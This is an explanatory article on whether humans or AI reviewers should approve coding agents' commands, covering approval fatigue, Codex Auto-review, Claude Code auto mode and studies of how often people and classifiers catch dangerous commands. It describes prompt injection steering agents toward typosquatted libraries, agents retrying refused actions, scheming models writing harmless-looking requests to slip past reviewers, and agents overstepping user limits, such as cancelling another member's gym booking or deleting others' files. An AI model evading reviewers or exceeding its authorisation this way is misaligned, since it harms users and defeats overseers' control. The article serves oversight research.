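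Defenders can also draw on Anthropic's broader argument that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that people approve less as they gain experience but keep watching.

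A phone would let these users keep watching an agent from the bus. But Anthropic published these findings six days before it announced Remote Control, so they cannot show whether people supervise as actively when away from the computer. The findings also mainly support using a phone to redirect an agent. They offer less support for approval requests, the phone control that most needs defending, because people who auto-approve everything and interrupt when something looks wrong have largely stopped using these requests.

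How often users refuse harmful commands would be a better test than how quickly they answer. If they refuse as often on a phone as at a desk, answering quickly does little harm. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Ricouard's guide gives refusal figures for either device.

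## The view that tapping "approve" is not oversight

Critics doubt that answering approval requests counts as oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

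People who hold this view think that someone who keeps answering requests stops looking closely at them within a day. Over months, someone who leaves the work to an agent gets out of practice and becomes a worse judge of what it proposes. The user is also poorly suited to checking requests, because the user wants the task finished.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by its purpose, reducing risk. To do this, a person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention) and the intention to do the job properly. Someone approving an agent's commands therefore needs to understand the action, have time and attention for it, and be able to refuse without unacceptable consequences. They should also be able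 to find out afterwards whether the decision was right, since otherwise they are unlikely to get better at it.

The theatre's developer, on the bus, may struggle to understand a request to download a date library. The phone can show the command, a diff or a source file, but why Codex chose that command is harder to see. Suppose Codex had read a web page recommending a malicious library whose name is one letter away from the real one. The request would look like any other download. In the security blog post *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control*, Darinor (2026) points out that approval boxes rarely show the dangerous part of a prompt injection, which is the text that steered the agent.

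*Approval is not oversight* (2026), by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, gives another example. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The gym's system did not check who was allowed to cancel a booking, so the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. The company argues that a permission prompt would not have helped, since the user had asked for a booking and got one. But a prompt that included the words "cancel another member's place" might well have stopped the cancellation.

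The developer has plenty of time to decide, because the download can wait until the evening, but they may be only half paying attention while they watch for their stop.

Refusing takes more effort than approving. After a refusal the task may stall, and the developer may have to think of an alternative and type it on a phone. Darinor argues that these incentives all encourage approval. The theatre can accept a stalled task because the refund fix can wait a day. An employee whose manager counts finished tasks may find it harder to refuse, and Mitchell and colleagues want employers to stop using such counts as targets.

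The developer may also never learn that an approval was a mistake. If the new library is broken, a test will probably fail, but if it secretly copies customers' addresses, every test may pass. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a milder case from a biology laboratory that evaluates coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, which is hard to do when approving commands from a phone on a bus.

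A tap can meet all these conditions, but it is not evidence that they were met, because the Mac receives the same answer whether the developer looked up the library or only wanted to clear the notification.

### How approval fatigue works

Much of approval fatigue comes from learning rather than tiredness. Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, so someone who has approved forty of them expects the next one to be harmless too, and is usually right. If one request in 500 is dangerous and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a developer would spend more than four hours checking for each dangerous request found. Skipping a check saves time immediately and almost never causes visible harm, so each skipped check makes the next one easier to skip. Sterz and colleagues call this "learned carelessness", a term they borrow from research on automation.

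Mitchell and colleagues explain the change with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for routine decisions and do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A dangerous request therefore reaches them when they are least ready to think about it. It may also look like the harmless ones, especially if an attacker who controls what the agent reads has made the command seem routine.

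People treat some other warnings in a similar way. The blogger Pan (2026) cites a large field study of the Chrome browser in which half of the users who clicked through a website security warning did so in under two seconds, hardly enough time to read it. But the figure excludes everyone who turned back at the warning, so it doesn't show that the warnings were useless. For approval requests themselves, Anthropic has measured a decline in catch rates over long sessions.

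### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about lost skill is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which computers handled routine control and people took over when something went wrong. Taking over required unusual skill, but this arrangement gave operators little practice, and better automation gives them even less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

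Operators also need to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly without that preparation has very little information to go on. Similarly, the developer on the bus may know the refund code well but not know what Codex has tried in the past hour.

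Codex users have it easier in some ways than the operators Bainbridge wrote about. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so a machine has to raise the alarm. An approval request is somewhat like an alarm, although it is triggered by a command crossing a set boundary rather than by harm. The command also waits while the user thinks, unlike a chemical reaction, which continues. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers".

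Mitchell and colleagues believe that AI agents are now having the effect Bainbridge described. Their position paper relies on other people's studies. In one of the most relevant, experienced developers supervising coding agents took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that they took shortcuts, but not that they had lost any ability. For evidence of lost ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from other fields, including studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They also cite personal testimony, such as a blog post and a Reddit thread. They describe no study that followed developers for months and tested whether they got worse at judging commands.

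They expect some readers to reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could reinforce itself. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training, tired users would in effect teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. They do not claim to have observed this.

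### Responsibility without the means

Another criticism is that approval requests shift blame to the user. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent would ask before consequential actions. They argue that companies often find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give users a usable account of what the agent has done. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no good way to foresee. Passi and Singh call these users "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

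A person who lacks the power, knowledge and self-control needed for effective oversight would still be recorded as having tapped "approve". But they may not be morally responsible, because by Sterz and colleagues' definition, responsibility has the same requirements.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and the software let participants choose from all six or only four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action they were offered. Those with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, while having two, four or six made no clear difference.

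An approval request resembles the one-action version of the experiment, since it offers a single proposal to accept or reject. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, which may be why people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, whereas refusing the download does keep the library off the developer's Mac. The experiment also measured only how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

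According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act makes the companies that supply high-risk AI systems partly responsible for oversight, by requiring them to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

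Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, and most coding agents are not among them. It is also not yet in force, and an online edition gives starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for different groups of systems. Sterz and colleagues examined the near-final text in 2024 and found parts of it vague. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

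Even so, Article 14 is a useful standard because it covers much more than the ability to approve or reject a command. By that standard, phone approval does well at letting a person stop or override the agent, but less well at helping them understand what it is doing.

### What the critics say about phones

Most of this criticism concerns approval in general. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Darinor mention phones, and Bainbridge was writing long before smartphones existed.

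A team at Google Cloud noticed developers clicking "Approve" by reflex and set quiet hours to keep requests from reaching them in the evenings and at weekends. A phone works against this by delivering requests anywhere, unless the user turns notifications off. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* warns of people becoming "less in the loop and more on call", though its main subject is agents that need people to observe the physical world for them. Axios' launch-day concern about multitasking on a small screen was directly about phones.

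A phone does not make all of the general problems worse. It probably makes commands harder to understand, but developers who leave the coding to an agent get out of practice whether they approve commands on a phone or at a desk. A phone could increase or reduce fatigue. It may bring requests when the user is tired, or it may spread them over the day, leaving time for the breaks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

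### Fewer requests, and better ones

Mitchell and colleagues do not want to abolish approval. They propose six kinds of measures to support the person who gives it:

| Measure | Example | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's | Companies that build agents |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent finishes related work and presents it for review as one diff | Companies that build agents |
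| Monitoring of oversight | The system plants known errors to see whether users notice | Companies that build agents, and employers |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | Employers |
| Workload limits | People take breaks and rotate between tasks | Employers |
| Separate roles | Someone who does not benefit from an approval decides whether to give it | Employers |

These measures have drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, and monitoring how people approve is a form of workplace surveillance. Separating roles would not help the theatre's developer, who works alone.

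Changkun, a blogger, writes that fatigue makes approving each action no more secure than having no approval at all. That goes too far, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless downloads may still stop at a command to erase the disk. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a person sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. A quick look may be enough to catch obvious dangers, but probably not a library with one wrong letter in its name.

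Attackers may also hold back because someone might read the command and refuse it. This deters them less if they can predict what people don't read, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents themselves might learn to predict this.

Others accept much of the criticism and conclude that agents should ask less often. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that intervening in every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns can come too late to prevent harm. They propose that the user set rules, values and limits before the agent starts, including when it must call a person, then review what happened and improve the rules for next time. Codex's sandbox and standing rules are a crude version of this, but Trębacz and colleagues describe its default mode as one that "requires frequent human approval".

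Darinor suggests that if users approve a type of request 99% of the time, the system should replace the request with a rule or drop it. This is risky as a general principle, because the other 1% might include requests that would publish customers' data. Whoever writes the rules has to recognise such cases in advance, and Passi and Singh point out that anticipating an agent's mistakes is also demanding.

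## The view that software should review most requests

On 30 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI brought Codex to the phone, Trębacz and colleagues on its alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued that people should answer far fewer approval requests. They share the critics' worry about fatigue, but they propose letting a second AI agent answer most requests for the user. OpenAI had released this feature, Auto-review, the week before.

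### The case for asking people less

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests make people less safe. Frustrated users look for ways around them, such as full access or very broad standing rules, and tired users approve commands they don't understand. A request that would be a safeguard on its own can therefore do harm if it is the fortieth of the day and the user responds by turning the sandbox off. The amount of harm depends on how many users do that, and Trębacz and colleagues offer little data on it.

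They also say a second agent might judge requests well because it has no task to complete. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the edge of the sandbox as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run. Using a separate model also makes these decisions easier to test, since OpenAI can give each new version the same requests and count the mistakes.

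Auto-review also gives a lone developer something like the separate roles that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But the separation is only partial, because OpenAI trained both models and they may miss the same problems.

### How Auto-review answers a request

Auto-review changes only who answers a request. Codex works in the same sandbox, and the same actions trigger a request. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Requests to operate another application on the user's screen still go to the user.

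Suppose the theatre's developer turns on Auto-review before catching the bus. When Codex asks to download the newer date library, the request goes to the reviewer, another Codex agent. The reviewer receives the exact command and a shortened transcript of the task. The transcript includes the developer's messages, the updates Codex showed them, and the relevant commands with their output, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to find out more, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

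Unlike most approval boxes, the transcript could include the text of a web page that led Codex to try to install a malicious library. The reviewer could then link the installation to the page, though the same text might also mislead the reviewer.

The reviewer then applies a written policy published by OpenAI. It should reject actions that would send private data or passwords to untrusted destinations, search for login details, weaken security in broad or lasting ways, or destroy things when there is a significant risk of irreversible damage. It also takes the user's intentions into account, so it may approve a risky-looking action that the user explicitly asked for. Individual users and companies can customise the policy, and the company's version takes precedence.

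If the reviewer approves the download, the command runs without a prompt on the developer's phone. If the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex must then find a materially safer alternative, such as converting the dates with the old library, or stop and ask the developer.

An agent could keep proposing variations of a refused request until one was approved. To prevent this, the version OpenAI documented in May interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

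The user can also approve an action that Auto-review has refused. In Codex's terminal interface, this approval covers one retry of exactly that action. The retry goes back to the reviewing software, which is told that the user approved it but can still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal.

### Ten thousand actions

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

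Approving by hand would have meant 240 times as many interruptions, in line with the team's claim that Auto-review stops for a person roughly 200 times less often. With Auto-review, a developer away from their desk would rarely get approval requests on their phone, instead of getting them all day.

These figures measure interruptions and cannot show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. That number depends heavily on the share of dangerous requests the reviewer refuses. If all seven refusals were correct, the reviewer could have refused 90% of about eight dangerous requests and let one through, or refused 30% of about 23 and let 16 through.

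OpenAI's everyday traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure that rate, so the team tested safety largely on synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted, for instance by permanently deleting something. It refused 99.3% of the actions that resulted from prompt injection.

The second figure covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Even if they are right, the score depends partly on what the testers count as dangerous.

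The team also checked whether Auto-review would hinder users by testing it on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. But the team thinks users approve too readily, so agreement with users is an odd measure of quality. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been commands that the staff should have refused.

### Anthropic removes the evidence on purpose

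Claude Code has a comparable setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of protection. One scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. The other is an AI model, called a classifier, that decides whether each proposed action may run.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same material at greater length and can allow the action.

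The classifier differs from Auto-review mainly in what it reads. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the output of its commands. Removing the messages prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Removing the output keeps out text that an attacker may have planted in a file or web page.

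The drawback is that the classifier may lack the information to identify what a command refers to. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against prompt injection. It also found that including the removed material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

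| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output | The user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's commands, without their output |
| What skips review | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already allow | Most reading, most file edits in the project folder, and commands that a narrow rule allows |
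| After a refusal | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
| When refusals pile up | The turn ends after 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews (May 2026) | Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 in a row, or 20 in the session |
| Default | Off in May 2026 | On for most paid plans since 14 August 2026 |

Codex returns control to the user by ending the turn, so the user has to decide what happens next. Claude Code instead shows an ordinary permission prompt, and approving the action also turns auto mode back on. Someone who taps "approve" by reflex would therefore allow an action just after the classifier had blocked several, and would also return the rest of the session to the classifier.

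### How well auto mode does in tests

Anthropic's first results included 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which staff had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. The first stage alone missed fewer but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut that share to 0.4%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the software overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand.

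By August, Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites, among other evidence, an experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. It also reports on real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

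That comparison favours auto mode but is not conclusive. An AI model graded the severity of the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, then tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

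Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, to compare auto mode with Auto-review in July. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Anthropic's better result is probably due mostly to its main models rather than its reviewer. Even with no reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded. The sandbox and Auto-review together therefore cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

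### When the instructions are vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 everyday system administration tasks: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or Git branches (separate lines of work). An instruction might be "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. For each task, fixed rules determine which items the agent may touch.

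The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond those rules. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through (81.0%). Many never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

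Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%. Their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Ji's team tested one agent model in April and ran each task once. An AI model judged the individual actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The reviewers missed 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the reviewers. The figures also vary from run to run. When Yang and colleagues gave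 Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

The most useful part of the study explains these misses. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this, and the reviewer approved the deletion of somebody else's. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and put the same actions to the reviewers again:

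| Coding agent | Forbidden actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves started again with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

The reviewers were at least partly at fault the first time. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a reviewer that cannot determine whose files an agent is about to delete should refuse and let the agent ask the user.

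A person has an advantage here because the user often knows things the request left out. The theatre's developer would know that the box-office manager still needs last season's booking files, even if Codex and its reviewer had no way to find out. But neither study gave the same requests to people, so the studies do not show how often a person would use that knowledge before tapping "approve".

Using a stronger reviewer model did not help in the November test. On a second pass, Codex's usual reviewer model approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions, and a stronger OpenAI model approved 82. Trębacz and colleagues had found in April that stronger models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, but that ability is of little use when the reviewer lacks the relevant fact.

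Some of Codex's remaining misses occurred because OpenAI's policy for Auto-review concentrates on serious harm. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer recognised that 76 of the 84 forbidden actions had little authorisation. It refused all 46 of these that it rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. AmPermBench counts these approvals as failures because the user had not permitted the actions.

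The study also bears on the disagreement over what a reviewer should read. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models in a common set-up, stating the limits cut the share of missed actions from 58% to 9%, and adding the output of earlier commands cut it to 2%. Without stated limits, the output did not reduce misses overall. These results support OpenAI's choice to include the output, but the researchers did not plant hostile text in it, the danger Anthropic wants to avoid.

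Users benefit from stating their limits at the start. "Fix the refund test, but don't touch last season's bookings" takes a few seconds to type, even on a phone. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block the actions it rules out. This protection can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

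### What a reviewer cannot guarantee

Trębacz and colleagues report that manual and automated tests found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They are fixing these cases but do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Unlike the sandbox, Auto-review relies on judgement, which may be wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. A person reading the same request on a phone would face both problems. The researchers recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning, which Auto-review does not receive.

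They eventually want people to be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April that this was not yet possible, but added in a footnote that the "far future" they had in mind might come as soon as late 2026. In November, OpenAI still listed Auto-review alongside sandboxing and other controls as part of how it runs persistent agents.

Anthropic has moved faster to hand approvals to software. By late November, Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor, unless a user or administrator had chosen another mode or the model did not support it. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Anthropic still tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

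According to OpenAI's documentation in May, requests went to the user unless they chose Auto-review. OpenAI was still changing the reviewer in mid-November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts OpenAI's release notes. The notes for 5 November also mention command rules that "require fresh human approval". With such a rule, the theatre's developer could presumably leave library downloads to Auto-review and still have Codex ask a person before it publishes anything to the live booking site.

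## Do people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it?

Asking a person to approve a command protects the user only if that person notices when something is wrong and refuses. Anthropic tested whether people do this in an August 2026 experiment, which it cited when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they worked. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

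The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
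| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If a person as attentive as these testers had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the drop reflects that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

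The early figure is more worrying than the decline. Five testers in six approved a dangerous command before approval fatigue had much time to build up in the session. On these numbers, a developer who cut fifty requests to five would still catch only about one dangerous command in six. (Some testers may have brought the habit with them from months of using coding agents.)

### What the testers had to lose

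It is unclear how much the testers knew about code. They are described as "paid professional testers" in the text of the announcement, but as "paid developers" in the caption of a chart from it that Willison reproduces. A professional tester could be someone who tests software for a living or someone who often takes part in paid studies. Anthropic gives no figures on their experience.

The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. If the theatre's developer approves a command that erases the disk, the bookings are gone, whereas a tester who approves it destroys, at worst, a temporary test environment. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore have come from testers who understood the command but let it run because nothing there mattered to them. Anthropic does not report asking them afterwards whether they had noticed the danger.

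This could change the result a lot without reversing it. If half of those who approved had noticed the danger and would have refused at work, the human catch rate would be about 57%, still well below auto mode's.

Other parts of the design probably made the testers more likely to notice the command than people at work would be. The testers knew somebody was watching their performance, the command was clearly dangerous, and no attacker had shaped the session to make it seem natural.

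Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to remove most permission prompts for many of its subscribers, and an agent that can work for hours without stopping is a more attractive product. It published the figures in a product announcement that doesn't list the dangerous commands or show how often auto mode blocked harmless ones in the same sessions. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the testers refused, so a reader can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from people recognizing danger rather than refusing commands at random.

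The choice of commands affects the result for auto mode more than the result for people. Auto mode does well on obviously dangerous commands but, as Ji and colleagues found, much less well when the user hasn't stated their limits. Willison found the general point convincing because he already thought constant confirmation makes people careless, but he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

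### Players who knew they should look

Two days earlier, software blogger Alex Wauters got a much better result from people playing his browser game, in which they approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, and others would wreck the computer or send its secrets to a stranger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs and found that the average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

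How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Scheduling a hidden command to run again later | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running an outsider's code | Installing a library with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Displaying the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

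Players missed commands that expose passwords and keys three times as often as obviously destructive ones. A command to delete the whole disk looks alarming even to someone in a hurry, but agents display files all day, and the player has to recognise that a particular file holds keys. The malicious date library that might fool the theatre's developer belongs in the third row, where players missed one threat in three. They did worst on a harmful script with a familiar name.

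Despite the good overall score, players blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes files that the next build will recreate, 45% of the time, and a command that switches to a company's internal package source 59% of the time. A developer who did this at work would often refuse commands the agent needs to run.

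Some commands had no right answer. Nearly 46% of players approved displaying `.zshrc`, a file of personal command-line settings. Some developers keep secret keys in it, so whether the command is dangerous depends on whose computer it is.

Players also missed more threats near the end of a run. Wauters sees signs of fatigue here but adds that players may have been rushing to finish before time ran out. The results are counted by run, and one person could play many times. Players also chose to take part, many presumably after seeing the game on Hacker News, so they may care more about security than most developers.

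### What rarity does to a reviewer

People caught about two thirds of the threats in the game and about one seventh in Anthropic's experiment. The game's players only had to judge commands, and they knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among routine ones, without a warning. Wauters cautions that threats are far rarer in daily work than in his game.

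A warning sign is less reliable when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose an unfamiliar web address is nine times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by nine. In the game, the odds rise from 34:66 to 306:66, so a command with such an address is dangerous about 82% of the time. If only one request in 500 is dangerous at work, the odds rise from 1:499 to 9:499, so a command with the same address is dangerous less than 2% of the time.

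A developer can therefore reasonably think that an odd-looking command is probably fine, but the decision to approve it also depends on how much damage it could do. At a risk of just under 2%, a one-minute check that always works is worthwhile if the damage would be worse than losing about an hour. Leaking the theatre's customer list would be far worse than that. The developer doesn't have time to investigate all 500 requests, but looking into the few odd ones would be worth the time.

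People do not seem to make this adjustment well, even when lives depend on it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 specialists at an urban hospital. They spread these X-rays over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the specialists read showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%.

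All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the hospital, so those cancers were not too faint to see. Nor is it likely that the specialists cared less in the hospital, where they believed they were looking at real patients. This weakens one excuse for Anthropic's testers, since having something to lose did not protect the specialists from missing rare cases. (The hospital and the laboratory differed in other ways too, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.)

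The evidence suggests that reviewers miss rare things mainly because they want more proof before raising an alarm, rather than because rare things become harder to recognise. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as tumours in scans or weapons in luggage. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

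The true shift may be smaller, because Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with striking results were overrepresented. They also found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Approving one harmless command after another may have a similar effect, which would fit the "learned carelessness" that Sterz and colleagues describe.

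### Other reasons for a missed command

Rarity probably does not explain the whole gap. It lowered the X-ray specialists' detection rate by 18 percentage points, whereas the rates in the game and Anthropic's experiment differ by 53 points. The specialists always knew they were supposed to look for cancer, while the testers had no such instruction.

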